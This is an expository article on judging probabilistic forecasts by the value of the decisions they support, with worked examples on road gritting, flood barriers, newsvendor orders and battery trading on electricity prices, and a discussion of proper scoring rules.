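# Evaluating probabilistic forecasts by the decisions they support, and when decision value cannot tell forecasts apart

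## Forecast distributions, actions and scores

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability to every possible outcome of something uncertain, such as whether a road will freeze tonight or what electricity will cost tomorrow evening. A point forecast gives one best guess instead. There are two established ways to judge probabilistic forecasts once the outcomes are known. A scoring rule is a formula that turns the forecast and the outcome into a number that does not depend on any particular user. Evaluation by decisions measures the gain or loss a particular user would get when using the forecast to make a decision. The two methods can rank the same forecasts differently, and evaluation by decisions can give the same value to forecasts that differ a great deal.

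### Two hours of electricity prices

In a day-ahead electricity market, traders buy and sell power one day before delivery, and each hour of delivery has its own price. Suppose tomorrow's price for one night hour will be either €40 or €60 per megawatt-hour, and the price for one evening hour either €80 or €100, with probability one half for each price. A set of probabilities covering every possible outcome is a *forecast distribution*. The probabilities for one hour alone are that hour's *marginal distribution*. The two marginal distributions don't determine how the prices move together, so many different forecasts fit them, including the two below.

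| Night price | Evening price | Probability in forecast A | Probability in forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 | €80 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| €40 | €100 | 1/4 | 0 |
| €60 | €80 | 1/4 | 0 |
| €60 | €100 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Each of the last two columns is a *joint distribution*, which gives the probability of every pair of prices. Both have the same marginals. In forecast A, the night price carries no information about the evening price, while in forecast B, a high evening price always follows a high night price. The forecasts differ in the *dependence* between the outcomes, which is the part of a joint distribution that its marginals don't determine.

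A real forecast for the day-ahead market has to cover prices in 24 hours, which have far too many possible combinations to list in a table, so forecasters usually supply a large number of simulated days instead. Hirsch and Ziel (2026) observe in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* that most research on probabilistic price forecasts deals only with the marginals. In practice, however, prices in different hours tend to rise and fall together.

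Whether the omission matters depends on how the forecast is used. For example, a battery owner might buy one megawatt-hour at night and sell it in the evening. Without storage losses, the margin under forecast B is €40 for certain. Under forecast A it is €20, €40 or €60, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The average is €40 under both forecasts, but an owner who worries about bad days may look at the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average result in a specified worst share of cases. For the worst quarter of cases, CVaR is €20 under A and €40 under B.

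### Losses and the best action

According to Wilks's *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, a decision problem needs at least two available actions, at least two possible events, probabilities for the events, and a result for every combination of action and event. A *loss function* $\ell(a,y)$ expresses each result as the user's loss from taking action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, with gains counted as negative losses. Money is the usual unit, but a measure of utility can replace it for a user who dislikes risk.

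Nobody knows $y$ in advance, so the user averages over the forecast distribution $P$. This gives the *expected loss* of each action, and the *best action* is the one that makes it smallest:

$$a_P=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim P}\,[\ell(a,Y)].$$

Statisticians call $a_P$ the Bayes act. It is best only on the assumption that the forecast is true.

Suppose a council can grit its roads for €10,000. Frost on ungritted roads causes €50,000 of accidents, and gritting prevents all of them. If the forecast probability of frost is $p$, the expected loss is €10,000 with gritting and €50,000 times $p$ without it. Gritting is therefore the better action when $p$ is above 0.2. This threshold is the *cost-loss ratio*, the cost $C$ of protection divided by the loss $L$ it prevents.

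Now suppose the forecast probability is 0.1 on a night when the true probability is 0.3. The council does not grit the roads. The *predicted value* of this choice, which is the expected result if the forecast is true, is a loss of €5,000. The true expected loss is €15,000, whereas gritting would have cost €10,000. The *regret*, which is the expected extra cost of acting on the forecast instead of the true probability, is therefore €5,000. The forecast's *decision score* is the loss the council actually incurs that night, either €50,000 or nothing. Its *decision value* is the average of the decision scores over many nights, with the sign reversed so that higher is better.

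### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule $S(P,y)$ sets a penalty for having issued the forecast distribution $P$ when the outcome turns out to be $y$. Lower is better. If the outcomes really come from a distribution $Q$, write $S(P,Q)$ for the expected penalty of forecast $P$. In the definition that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, use, the rule is *proper* if

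$$S(Q,Q)\le S(P,Q)\quad\text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

which means that no other report does better on average than the true distribution. It is *strictly proper* if equality holds only when $P=Q$, so that every false report costs something. The sign needs watching in older work: Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, and their inequality runs the other way.

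Plausible formulas can fail this test. Let $y$ be 1 if there is frost and 0 if there is none, and suppose the forecaster pays the absolute difference $|p-y|$. If the true probability is 0.7, the expected penalty is $0.7(1-p)+0.3p=0.7-0.4p$, which is smallest at $p=1$. A forecaster who believes 0.7 does best by announcing certain frost. In 1950 Glenn Brier, who wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play, squared the difference instead:

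$$S_{\text{Brier}}(p,y)=(p-y)^2.$$

If the true probability is 0.3, a forecaster who reports it expects a Brier score of $0.3\times 0.7^2+0.7\times 0.3^2=0.21$. Reporting 0.2 raises the expected score to 0.22, and reporting 0.5 raises it to 0.25. The excess is always the squared difference between the reported and true probabilities. The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the weather, and no forecaster who knows only the true probability can expect a lower score.

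The *logarithmic score* depends only on what the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred:

$$S_{\log}(P,y)=-\log p(y),$$

where $p(y)$ is the forecast probability of $y$, or the probability density if $y$ can take any value on a scale. Its penalty grows without limit as $p(y)$ approaches zero.

For a single number such as a price, meteorologists mostly use the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). With $F(x)$ for the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $x$, and with $X$ and $X'$ for two independent draws from the forecast, it is

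$$\text{CRPS}(P,y)=\int \big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\big)^2dx=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The first expression is a Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most $x$", added up over all thresholds $x$. The second is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome, less half the average distance between two draws from the forecast.

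The *energy score* carries the same idea over to several outcomes at once. The outcome $\mathbf{y}$ is now a list of numbers, such as the prices of a whole day, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the ordinary straight-line distance:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(P,\mathbf{y})=\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{X}-\mathbf{y}\|^{\beta}-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{X}-\mathbf{X}'\|^{\beta},\qquad 0<\beta<2.$$

With one outcome and $\beta=1$, the energy score reduces to the CRPS. All four scores are strictly proper for the kind of forecast they apply to, though the last two need distributions with finite averages. The CRPS applies to one outcome at a time, so it cannot distinguish the two electricity forecasts, whose marginals are identical. If forecast B is the true distribution, the expected CRPS is €5 per hour for both A and B. The energy score with $\beta=1$ is computed from the pair of prices, and its expected value is about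 7.07 for B and 8.54 for A.

A strictly proper score guarantees that the true distribution scores best in the long run. But usually none of the competing forecasts is the true distribution, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can then rank the forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. Choosing a score therefore means choosing which errors count most. Evaluation by decisions is closely related to scoring rules, since a decision score is itself proper, though seldom strictly so, and the Brier score amounts to an average of losses over many cost-loss ratios.

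### From weather warnings to economics

Meteorologists judged forecasts by their usefulness long before the present mathematics existed. Wilks traces this practice to 1922, when Ångström and Bilham each studied a problem much like the council's, but with plain warnings instead of probabilities. Thompson proposed the cost-loss problem in 1950, and Edward Epstein brought Bayesian decision analysis into meteorology in 1962. Epstein's student Allan Murphy defined a measure of forecast performance based on economic value in 1977. The measure seems to have gone unused until Richardson and Wilks rediscovered the approach around 2000.

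*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) drew a lasting distinction between three things that people mean by a good forecast. Consistency is the match between what forecasters believe and what they issue, quality is the match between forecasts and observations, and value is the benefit that decision makers get from using the forecasts. Scoring rules measure quality, and a proper scoring rule also removes any incentive to issue a forecast that differs from what the forecaster believes. Murphy argued that weather forecasts have "no intrinsic value in an economic sense" and gain value only by changing what someone does.

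Economists took longer to adopt the idea. Clive Granger had argued in 1969 that squared error is often the wrong measure of what a mistake costs. In one of his examples, retold by Clements (2017) in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, a bank has to decide how large a computer to buy. If it over-predicts its business, it pays for a machine it does not need, and if it under-predicts, it cannot handle its accounts. There is no reason the two mistakes should cost the same. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Forecast Evaluation* (1996), Granger and Pesaran proposed judging forecasts by their average realised value to the decision maker. In *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* (2000), they complained that standard textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned the approach. Elliott and Timmermann, in a later review, list that work and a 2002 chapter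 by Pesaran and Skouras as early statements of why the user's loss function matters.

Clements illustrates Granger and Pesaran's basic case with road gritting. Let $s_t$ be 1 if night $t$ brings frost and 0 otherwise, let $p_t$ be the forecast probability, and let $q$ be the threshold above which gritting pays. Leaving aside the part of the result that no forecast can change, the average value over $T$ nights is

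$$\bar v=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} b\,(s_t-q)\,\mathbf{1}\{p_t>q\}.$$

For the council above, $b$ is €50,000 and $q$ is 0.2. Compared with never gritting, each gritted night gains €40,000 if frost comes and loses €10,000 if it does not. If $q$ equals the share of nights with frost, the average gain over all nights is proportional to the Kuipers score, which meteorologists had long used to measure accuracy. This score is the share of frosts for which the council gritted, minus the share of frost-free nights on which it gritted.

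### Why users like it, and what it leaves out

Much of the appeal of evaluating forecasts by decisions is that the results come in units users care about. A fall of 0.01 in the Brier score means little to a council treasurer, and Hirsch and Ziel report that the pressing question in energy companies is whether better scores lead to better decisions, measured in money. Wilks gives an invented set of reliable forecasts for bad weather that strikes on 30% of occasions. A user whose cost-loss ratio is also 0.3, and who knows only the 30% figure, loses 0.30 times $L$ per occasion on average. Acting on the individual forecasts reduces that to about 0.17 times $L$, by the figures in Wilks's table. Lives are a more natural unit than money for the governor mentioned in Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* (2014), who may have to evacuate a coastal city before a hurricane.

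Users also do not want to pay for accuracy they cannot use. The Brier score penalises a forecaster who reports 0.9 when the true probability of frost is 0.6, but the error costs the council nothing because it grits at either probability.

Which errors are harmless depends on the user, because the decision maker's preferences, opportunities and constraints all enter into the evaluation (Granger and Machina, *Forecasting and Decision Theory*). A neighbouring council with more expensive grit and a threshold of 0.7 would grit at 0.9 but not at 0.6. Two users can therefore prefer different forecasts, and Clements (2005), in *Decision-based Evaluation*, shows that only the true distribution is best for every user, whatever their loss function.

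The same tolerance limits what an evaluator can learn. The formula for $\bar v$ uses the forecast probability only to compare it with $q$, so the forecaster who reports 0.9 and the one who reports 0.6 earn the council the same amount every night, whatever the weather. Two forecasts that lead to the same action in this way are *indistinguishable for a decision*, and more data will not help to tell them apart. The *discriminatory power* of an evaluation is its ability to distinguish forecasts of different quality, and it is low when the evaluation rates many different forecasts equally. For example, forecasts A and B are indistinguishable for a battery owner who cares only about average profit. The owner buys at night and sells in the evening on either forecast and makes the same profit, although one of the forecasts is wrong about how the prices move together.

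## Turning a decision into a score

To measure a forecast's value to a user, an evaluator needs a complete written description of the user's decision, and ready-made ones are rare. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) looked for weather-dependent decisions already written as cost functions and found none. They suggest that real cost functions may often be commercially or politically sensitive. They instead invented plausible ones for frost protection, heat protection and wind power.

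### Writing the decision down

Suppose a warehouse stands beside a river that sometimes floods in spring, and the owner can put up a barrier beforehand. The table shows what an evaluator has to settle before looking at any outcomes. Amounts are in thousands of euros.

| To settle | Flood barrier |
|---|---|
| Actions | Put up the barrier, or leave it in storage |
| Loss for each action and outcome | With the barrier, 10 whether or not the river floods; without it, 100 in a flood and 0 otherwise |
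| What the user knows, and when | The forecast issued two days before high water, since assembly takes a day |
| Constraints | One barrier, which goes up completely or not at all |
| Attitude to risk | Only the average cost matters |
| Rule for ties | If both actions have the same expected cost, put up the barrier |
| Baseline | The best the owner could do knowing only how often the river floods |

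Choosing the losses takes most of the judgement. The table assumes that the barrier keeps out all the water, which makes this a cost-loss problem with a ratio of 10/100, or 0.1. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson gives the threshold for any problem with two actions and two events as the cost of acting needlessly, divided by the sum of that cost and the net saving from acting when the event occurs. If a flood still caused damage of 20 behind the barrier, acting would reduce the loss from 100 to 30, a net saving of 70, and the threshold would rise to 10/80, or 0.125.

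Losses can also change gradually. In Raeth and Ludwig's frost problem, unprotected plants die at or below a critical temperature and are safe from three degrees above it, and the loss from leaving them unprotected falls steadily in between. Past decisions may matter too. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* uses losses that compound when one extreme follows another, and also allows for users who lose trust after repeated false alarms. In that study, the value of the forecasts is highly sensitive to the assumptions about compounding.

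The timing of decisions determines what counts as an action. A battery owner who commits to tomorrow's trades today chooses one schedule, but an owner who learns the night price before deciding about the evening chooses a plan, with a separate evening trade for each possible night price. Constraints also limit which actions are available. An evaluator who ignores the battery's one-megawatt-hour capacity will credit the forecast with profits that nobody could have made.

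For a user who dislikes risk, Richardson replaces money with utility and finds the utilities by offering the user hypothetical gambles. We could ask the warehouse owner what chance of losing 100 would be exactly as bad as paying 10 for certain. An owner who cares only about average cost will answer 10%. One who is more worried about a flood might answer 7%, and should then put up the barrier whenever the forecast probability exceeds 0.07. This owner still compares averages, but of utility instead of cost.

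### From losses to a proper score

With the decision written down, every forecast distribution $P$ leads to a best action $a_P$. The decision score is the loss from that action when the outcome turns out to be $y$:

$$S(P,y)=\ell(a_P,y).$$

*Informational Substitutes (2017)* illustrates this with a forecaster who reports probabilities. The scoring procedure finds the best decision given those probabilities, and the forecaster receives whatever that decision earns.

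The score is proper. The proof in Dawid and Musio (2014), *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, fits on one line. Let $Q$ be the true distribution. Then

$$S(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}[\ell(a_P,Y)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}[\ell(a_Q,Y)]=S(Q,Q).$$

The inequality holds because $a_Q$ is defined as the action with the lowest expected loss under $Q$, so $a_P$ cannot have a lower one. This is true whatever the actions are and however many outcomes there are, so the argument applies to both a barrier and a day of electricity trading. It does not show that the score is strictly proper, because $P$ and $Q$ may differ and still share a best action.

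The proof requires a best action to exist. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) gives an example where none does. The forecaster chooses a mean and a variance, and the loss is the squared error divided by the variance. A larger variance always reduces the expected loss, so no choice is best. Putting an upper limit on the variance solves the problem.

When a forecast makes two actions equally good, the score can depend on which one is chosen. If a forecaster gives a flood probability of 0.1, both actions have an expected cost of 10 under the forecast. But if the true probability is 0.15, putting up the barrier costs 10 and leaving it in storage costs 15 on average. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, therefore select one best action for each forecast. Any choice keeps the score proper, but the evaluator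 has to make it before seeing the outcomes, because someone who breaks ties afterwards can always pick the action that happened to work.

Grünwald and Dawid also assume that the action does not affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions (2025)* relaxes this assumption by allowing the action to affect the outcome, as long as the forecast influences the outcome only through the action. A published flood forecast could break that condition by prompting a town upstream to open its sluices, which would change the probability of a flood whatever the warehouse owner did.

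The predicted loss and the regret can both be written in terms of the decision score:

$$\text{predicted loss}=S(P,P),\qquad \text{regret}=S(P,Q)-S(Q,Q).$$

The predicted loss is the predicted value with its sign reversed. The regret is never negative, as proved above. Dawid and Musio call $S(Q,Q)$ the entropy of $Q$ and the regret a discrepancy, because for the logarithmic score these two quantities are Shannon entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Grünwald and Dawid show that when the action is a single number and the loss is its squared distance from the outcome, the best action is the mean of $Q$ and the entropy is the variance of $Q$.

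### Every proper score comes from some decision

The construction also works in reverse. Given any proper scoring rule $S$, let the decision be which distribution to report, with loss $\ell(R,y)=S(R,y)$ for reporting $R$. Since $S$ is proper, reporting $P$ is a best action for anyone who believes $P$, so the decision score is $S$ again. *Persuasive Privacy (2026)* includes this proof "for completeness" and calls it somewhat trivial. *Proper Calibeating (2026)* states both directions as a single proposition and calls the equivalence well known, citing Savage (1971). *Calibration Error for Decision Making (2024)* uses the equivalence to treat payoffs and proper scores as interchangeable.

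For the Brier score, the actions are all the numbers from 0 to 1, and the loss from choosing $a$ is $(a-y)^2$. This is a valid decision problem, although hardly anyone outside forecasting faces it. The equivalence guarantees that every proper score corresponds to some decision problem, but that problem may not interest any actual user.

The Brier decision differs from an everyday one in how the predicted loss varies with the forecast probability $p$. For the flood barrier, the predicted loss is the smaller of $100p$ and 10. Plotted against $p$, it is a rising straight line that turns flat at $p=0.1$, with one straight piece for each action. For the Brier score, the plot is the smooth curve $p(1-p)$. *U-Calibration (2023)* proves that, for a yes-or-no event, a proper score whose plot consists of finitely many straight pieces comes from a decision with finitely many actions. The Brier score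 needs a continuous range of actions because its curve has no straight pieces.

Raeth and Ludwig conclude from the equivalence that anyone who evaluates forecasts with the CRPS implicitly accepts the costs that go with it, and that those costs may put too little weight on the part of the distribution that matters to the user.

The equivalence also suggests a way to repair an improper score. The absolute difference $|p-y|$ is improper because a forecaster who believes 0.7 does best by announcing 1. Brehmer and Gneiting treat the announcement as an action and let the evaluator choose it for the forecaster. The forecaster reports 0.7, the evaluator replaces it with 1, and the penalty is 0 if the event occurs and 1 if it does not. The result is the misclassification rate, a common measure in machine learning. It is proper, but it gives forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 the same penalty.

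### The flood barrier with three forecasters

Suppose the true probability of a flood is 0.15 every spring. Forecaster A gives a probability of 0.08 every year, B gives 0.40 and D gives 0.01. I skip the letter C because it already stands for the cost, and these forecasters are unrelated to the electricity forecasts A and B. The barrier is worth putting up if the probability is above 0.1.

| Forecaster | Flood probability | Best action | Predicted cost | True expected cost | Regret |
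|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | Do nothing | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| B | 0.40 | Put up the barrier | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| D | 0.01 | Do nothing | 1 | 15 | 5 |

In a single spring, an owner who follows A or D pays either 100 or nothing, while one who follows B always pays 10. Over twenty springs, with three floods on average, an owner can expect to pay 300 by following A or D and 200 by following B. Owners do better with B, even though A is much closer to the truth, because B's large overestimate of the danger still leads them to the right choice, the barrier.

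The ranking changes if the barrier costs 30. The threshold is then 0.3, so A and D still do nothing and have an expected cost of 15. B puts up the barrier and pays 30, with a regret of 15. A forecast causes regret here only when the threshold lies between the forecast and the true probability. A therefore has regret when the barrier costs between 8 and 15, D when it costs between 1 and 15, and B when it costs between 15 and 40. A never does worse than D, but whether A or B does better depends on the barrier's cost.

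The general-purpose scores give two further rankings:

| Forecaster | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.132 | 0.450 |
| B | 0.190 | 0.572 |
| D | 0.147 | 0.699 |

Both scores rank A first. The Brier score ranks B last because 0.40 is furthest from 0.15. The logarithmic score ranks D last because it heavily penalizes a forecast of only 1% when a flood occurs. Neither score accounts for the cost of the barrier.

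A ratio of 0.1 is not unusually low for real users. Richardson cites estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. Only a few such studies exist, but they fit the general economic argument that low ratios are more common than high ones.

### Relative economic value

An expected cost of 15 means little without something to compare it with. Meteorologists usually compare it with two benchmarks. One is a user who knows only how often the event happens, which they call *climatology*, and who therefore always protects or never does, whichever is cheaper. The other is a user with perfect forecasts, who protects only when the event is about to occur. If $o$ is the frequency of the event, their average costs are

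$$E_{\text{clim}}=\min(C,\,oL),\qquad E_{\text{perfect}}=oC.$$

Let $E_{\text{forecast}}$ be the average cost for someone who acts on the forecast. The *relative economic value* is

$$V=\frac{E_{\text{clim}}-E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{clim}}-E_{\text{perfect}}},$$

which is 0 for climatology and 1 for a perfect forecast. Palmer and Richardson point out that a user can easily turn $V$ back into money by multiplying it by what perfect forecasts would save.

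For the warehouse with a protection cost of 10, the cost under climatology is the smaller of 10 and 15, which is 10. Perfect forecasts would reduce it to 1.5. For A,

$$V=\frac{10-15}{10-1.5}\approx-0.59,$$

and D's value is the same. B's value is 0. A negative value means that the owner would do better to ignore the forecast and follow the climatological rule. B cannot exceed 0 because the forecast never changes, so it leads to the same action every year, and the climatological user already takes the better of the two constant actions.

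A forecast has positive value only if it distinguishes dangerous years from safe ones. Suppose the flood probability is 0.02 in three years out of four and 0.54 in the fourth, which still averages 0.15. If a forecaster reports these probabilities, the owner puts up the barrier only in the dangerous years. The average cost is 2.5 for the barrier plus 1.5 for floods in the other years, a total of 4, so the value is $(10-4)/8.5$, or about 0.71.

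Relative value depends heavily on the user. Richardson plots it for a single yes-or-no forecast of more than 1 mm of rain, issued five days ahead by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts during the winter of 2001–02. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, while those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, object that relative value covers only yes-or-no decisions with the cost-loss structure, made by users who are indifferent to risk. They propose relative utility value, which drops all three restrictions.

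Published values often measure something slightly different from what a user would want to know. Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2015), in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, distinguish the value to a user who takes the forecast *at face value*, acting when the probability exceeds $C/L$, from the *potential value* that the same forecast could have after recalibration. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *MW-Nowcast*, report something close to potential value. Their system, developed at Microsoft, predicts heavy rain up to six hours ahead by running four simulations and counting how many exceed a given intensity. For each cost-loss ratio, they try every available probability threshold on the test data and report the highest relative value. On US data, their system kept positive value over a broad range of cost-loss ratios at four and six hours, when its competitors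 had almost none.

All the systems in that comparison had the same advantage, so it helps show which one carries more usable information, but it does not show what a user would have gained by acting on the probabilities as issued. Suppose the warehouse owner could choose the threshold afterwards. With a threshold of 0.05, the owner would put up the barrier in response to forecaster A's 0.08, and A's value would rise from −0.59 to 0. A threshold of 0.005 would likewise raise D's value to 0. All three forecasters would then have the same value, and the result would no longer reflect their errors.

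The baseline needs a similar check. Calculating the frequency $o$ from the test period gives the climatological user information that nobody had at the time. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues warn that, for a related skill score, this puts the forecast at a disadvantage, especially when the sample is small.

### How many newspapers to order

Many decisions are about how much to do. In the *newsvendor problem*, a vendor orders newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. Each copy costs €1 and sells for €4, and unsold copies are worthless. Suppose the forecast gives a probability of 0.3 each to demand for 20, 30 and 40 copies, and 0.1 to demand for 50.

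| Copies ordered | Probability of selling them all | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | €60 |
| 30 | 0.7 | €78 |
| 40 | 0.4 | €84 |
| 50 | 0.1 | €78 |

The best order is 40. Each extra copy is its own cost-loss problem, in which the vendor pays €1 to avoid missing a €4 sale, so a copy is worth ordering if its probability of selling is above 1/4. The fortieth copy sells with probability 0.4, but the forty-first sells with probability only 0.1.

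Ben Bouallègue and colleagues describe the general problem as choosing a level of protection $x$ when each unit of protection costs $C$ and each unit of unprotected demand costs $L$. Compared with a user who knew the outcome $y$ in advance, the loss is

$$\ell(x,y)=\begin{cases}C\,(x-y) & \text{if } y<x,\\ (L-C)\,(y-x) & \text{if } y\ge x.\end{cases}$$

The vendor loses €1 for every unsold copy and €3 for every missed sale. With an order of 40, the decision score is €20 if 20 customers come and €30 if 50 do. The best action is the *quantile* of the forecast at level $1-C/L$, which is the smallest quantity that has at least that probability of covering demand. The vendor's level is 0.75, and the forecast gives a probability of 0.6 that demand is at most 30 and 0.9 that it is at most 40, so the best order is 40. Dividing the decision score by $L$ gives the *quantile score*, a standard measure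 of how good a quantile forecast is.

Ordering a single best guess, the forecast's average demand of 32 copies, would lower the vendor's expected profit to €79.20. The right quantile also differs between users with the same forecast. If copies sold for only €2, the quantile level would be 0.5 and the best order 30 copies. Energy producers face a similar problem when they promise in advance how much they will deliver. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues mention solar producers who sell any surplus at a reduced price but pay a heavy penalty for a shortfall, and so should promise less than they expect to produce.

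The vendor uses only one number from the forecast, however detailed it is. A forecast that gave a 100% probability to exactly 40 customers would have led to the same order, and so to the same profit as the original forecast, however many customers came.

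## Checking that an honest forecast earns the most

The proof that a decision score is proper assumes that the user takes the best action under the forecast and that the evaluator uses the same loss that the user tried to minimise. If either assumption fails, a forecaster who knows the true distribution may earn more by reporting a different one.

### Battery trading with quantile limits

Many studies of electricity price forecasts measure value with a trading rule from *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (2023). A battery owner places a *limit order* to buy in the hour of the next day with the lowest median price forecast, and one to sell in the hour with the highest. The buy order goes through only if the market price is at or below its limit, and the sell order only if the price is at or above its limit. Orders that go through trade at the market price, whatever the limit was.

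At level $\alpha$, the owner sets the buy limit at the forecast's $1-\alpha$ quantile for the price in the buying hour, and the sell limit at its $\alpha$ quantile for the price in the selling hour. At level 0.2, for example, the owner buys unless the night price falls in the top fifth of its forecast distribution. Most trades go through at a low $\alpha$, and raising it restricts the owner to better prices. In *Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices* (2023), the level reflects the trader's appetite for risk. *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models* (2025) treats the resulting profit as another measure of a probabilistic forecast's quality.

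Hirsch and Ziel show that a forecaster can game this rule. They simplify it by assuming that either both orders go through or neither does. (In the original version one order can go through alone, and the owner corrects the battery's charge with an unlimited order the next day.) Let $P_b$ be the price in the buying hour and $P_s$ the price in the selling hour. For one megawatt-hour and no storage losses, their Proposition 1 becomes

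$$\mathbb{E}[\text{profit}]=\Pr(\text{both orders go through})\times\mathbb{E}[P_s-P_b\mid\text{both go through}].$$

An *overdispersed* forecast, one more spread out than the true distribution, raises the buy limit and lowers the sell limit. More trades go through, but the additional ones earn less than the rest. Total profit rises if the increase in the number of trades outweighs the lower earnings on the additional ones.

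Suppose the two prices are independent and normally distributed, with means of €50 and €100 and a standard deviation of €10. At level 0.2, the true forecast sets the limits at €58.42 and €91.58. Each order goes through with probability 0.8, so both do with probability 0.64. The average margin on completed trades is €57.00, and the expected profit is about €36.5. A forecast with twice the true standard deviation moves the limits to €66.83 and €83.17. Completed trades then earn a smaller average margin, which lowers the expected profit by €3.2, but more trades go through, which adds €14.0. The expected profit rises to about €47.3.

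The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a market with means of €90 and €100 and a standard deviation of €20.

| Standard deviation in the forecast | Probability of trading | Expected profit, means 50 and 100 | Expected profit, means 90 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true value | 0.44 | €26.8 | €14.1 |
| True value | 0.64 | €36.5 | €15.4 |
| Twice the true value | 0.91 | €47.3 | €12.8 |

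In the first market, the limits mostly block good trades. If the night price is €60 and the evening price €100, the true forecast's limits block a trade that would earn €40. An owner maximising expected profit would buy at any price up to the expected evening price, about €100, and sell at any price above about €50. Almost every trade would then go through, for an expected profit of €50. The quantile rule breaks the first condition because it does not give the best action under the forecast. The evaluator can apply the repair that Brehmer and Gneiting describe for improper scores by replacing the fixed quantiles with the limits that maximise expected profit under each forecast. No forecast can then do better on average than the true one.

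An owner who insists on level 0.2 does earn the additional €10.8 by using the doubled forecast, but the gain does not come from better information about prices. The true forecast used at level 0.046 would produce the same limits, and so the same profit, as the doubled forecast at level 0.2.

In the second market the limits are useful because many of the possible trades lose money. The true forecast does best in the table, but only because level 0.2 happens to be almost ideal for these prices. At level 0.05, the true forecast earns the owner €12.9, while an overconfident forecast with half the true standard deviation earns €15.4.

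Hirsch and Ziel find the same pattern in simulations with normally distributed prices, where they vary the gap between the means, the volatility, the quantile level $\alpha$ and the spread of the forecast. Overdispersion raises profit when the gap is wide and volatility is low. When the gap is narrow, volatility is high and $\alpha$ is low, it reduces profit by allowing trades that lose money.

A second set of simulations uses mean prices of 90 and 100, a standard deviation of 20, and a correlation of 0, 0.4 or 0.8 between the two prices. As the correlation rises, trades go through less often and profits fall, especially at high $\alpha$. The fall is smaller for overdispersed forecasts. The extreme case, in which both prices always rise and fall by the same amount, shows why. The margin is then €10 every day, so the owner should always trade. At level 0.2, however, the true forecast blocks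 the purchase on the most expensive fifth of days and the sale on the cheapest fifth, which leaves trades on 60% of days and an average profit of €6. Doubling the spread of the forecast raises the average profit to €9.1.

This is the opposite of what a risk-averse trader would want. Prices that move together make the margin safer. Hirsch and Ziel show this by comparing the battery to a portfolio that holds one asset and has sold another. The quantile rule cannot account for prices moving together, because it sets each limit from one hour's marginal distribution.

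### Planning for one goal and reporting another

The second condition fails when the evaluator reports a different quantity from the one the user optimised. Suppose a cautious battery owner trades only if the CVaR for the worst quarter of cases is above zero. Tomorrow's trade will earn €30 with probability 0.8 and lose €10 with probability 0.2. The worst quarter consists of all the losses and a few of the gains, and its average is

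$$\frac{0.2\times(-10)+0.05\times 30}{0.25}=-2.$$

With a true forecast, the owner stays out of the market and earns nothing. If the forecast puts the probability of a loss at only 0.1, the calculated CVaR is €14 and the owner trades, earning €22 on average. An evaluator who ranks the forecasts by total profit will prefer the one that understated the risk, although it led the owner to make a trade they would have refused had they known the true risk.

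The same can happen with a user who maximises expected utility. The anxious warehouse owner from the flood example puts up the barrier whenever the forecast probability of a flood exceeds 0.07. If the true probability is 0.08, an honest forecast leads the owner to put up the barrier at a cost of 10. A false forecast of 0.05 leads the owner to leave it down, which lowers the average cost to 8 but also lowers average utility. The proof holds again if evaluators report utility instead of cost. CVaR needs more care because it cannot be calculated from a single day's profit, and evaluators can score it only together with the quantile that marks off the worst cases.

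Traders often report the *Sharpe ratio*, the average profit divided by its standard deviation, to account for risk. But this can reward a forecast for keeping its user out of profitable trades. Suppose a trade earns €10 for certain on half of all days, and either €10 or €90, with equal probability, on the others. An owner with a true forecast trades every day, makes €30 on average and has a Sharpe ratio of 0.87. If a false forecast of losses kept the owner from trading on the volatile days, the average profit would fall to €5 but the Sharpe ratio would rise to 1.00, even though none of the missed trades could have lost money. Hirsch and Ziel suspect a similar effect in their German data, where a crude forecast that led to very conservative plans had surprisingly high Sharpe ratios.

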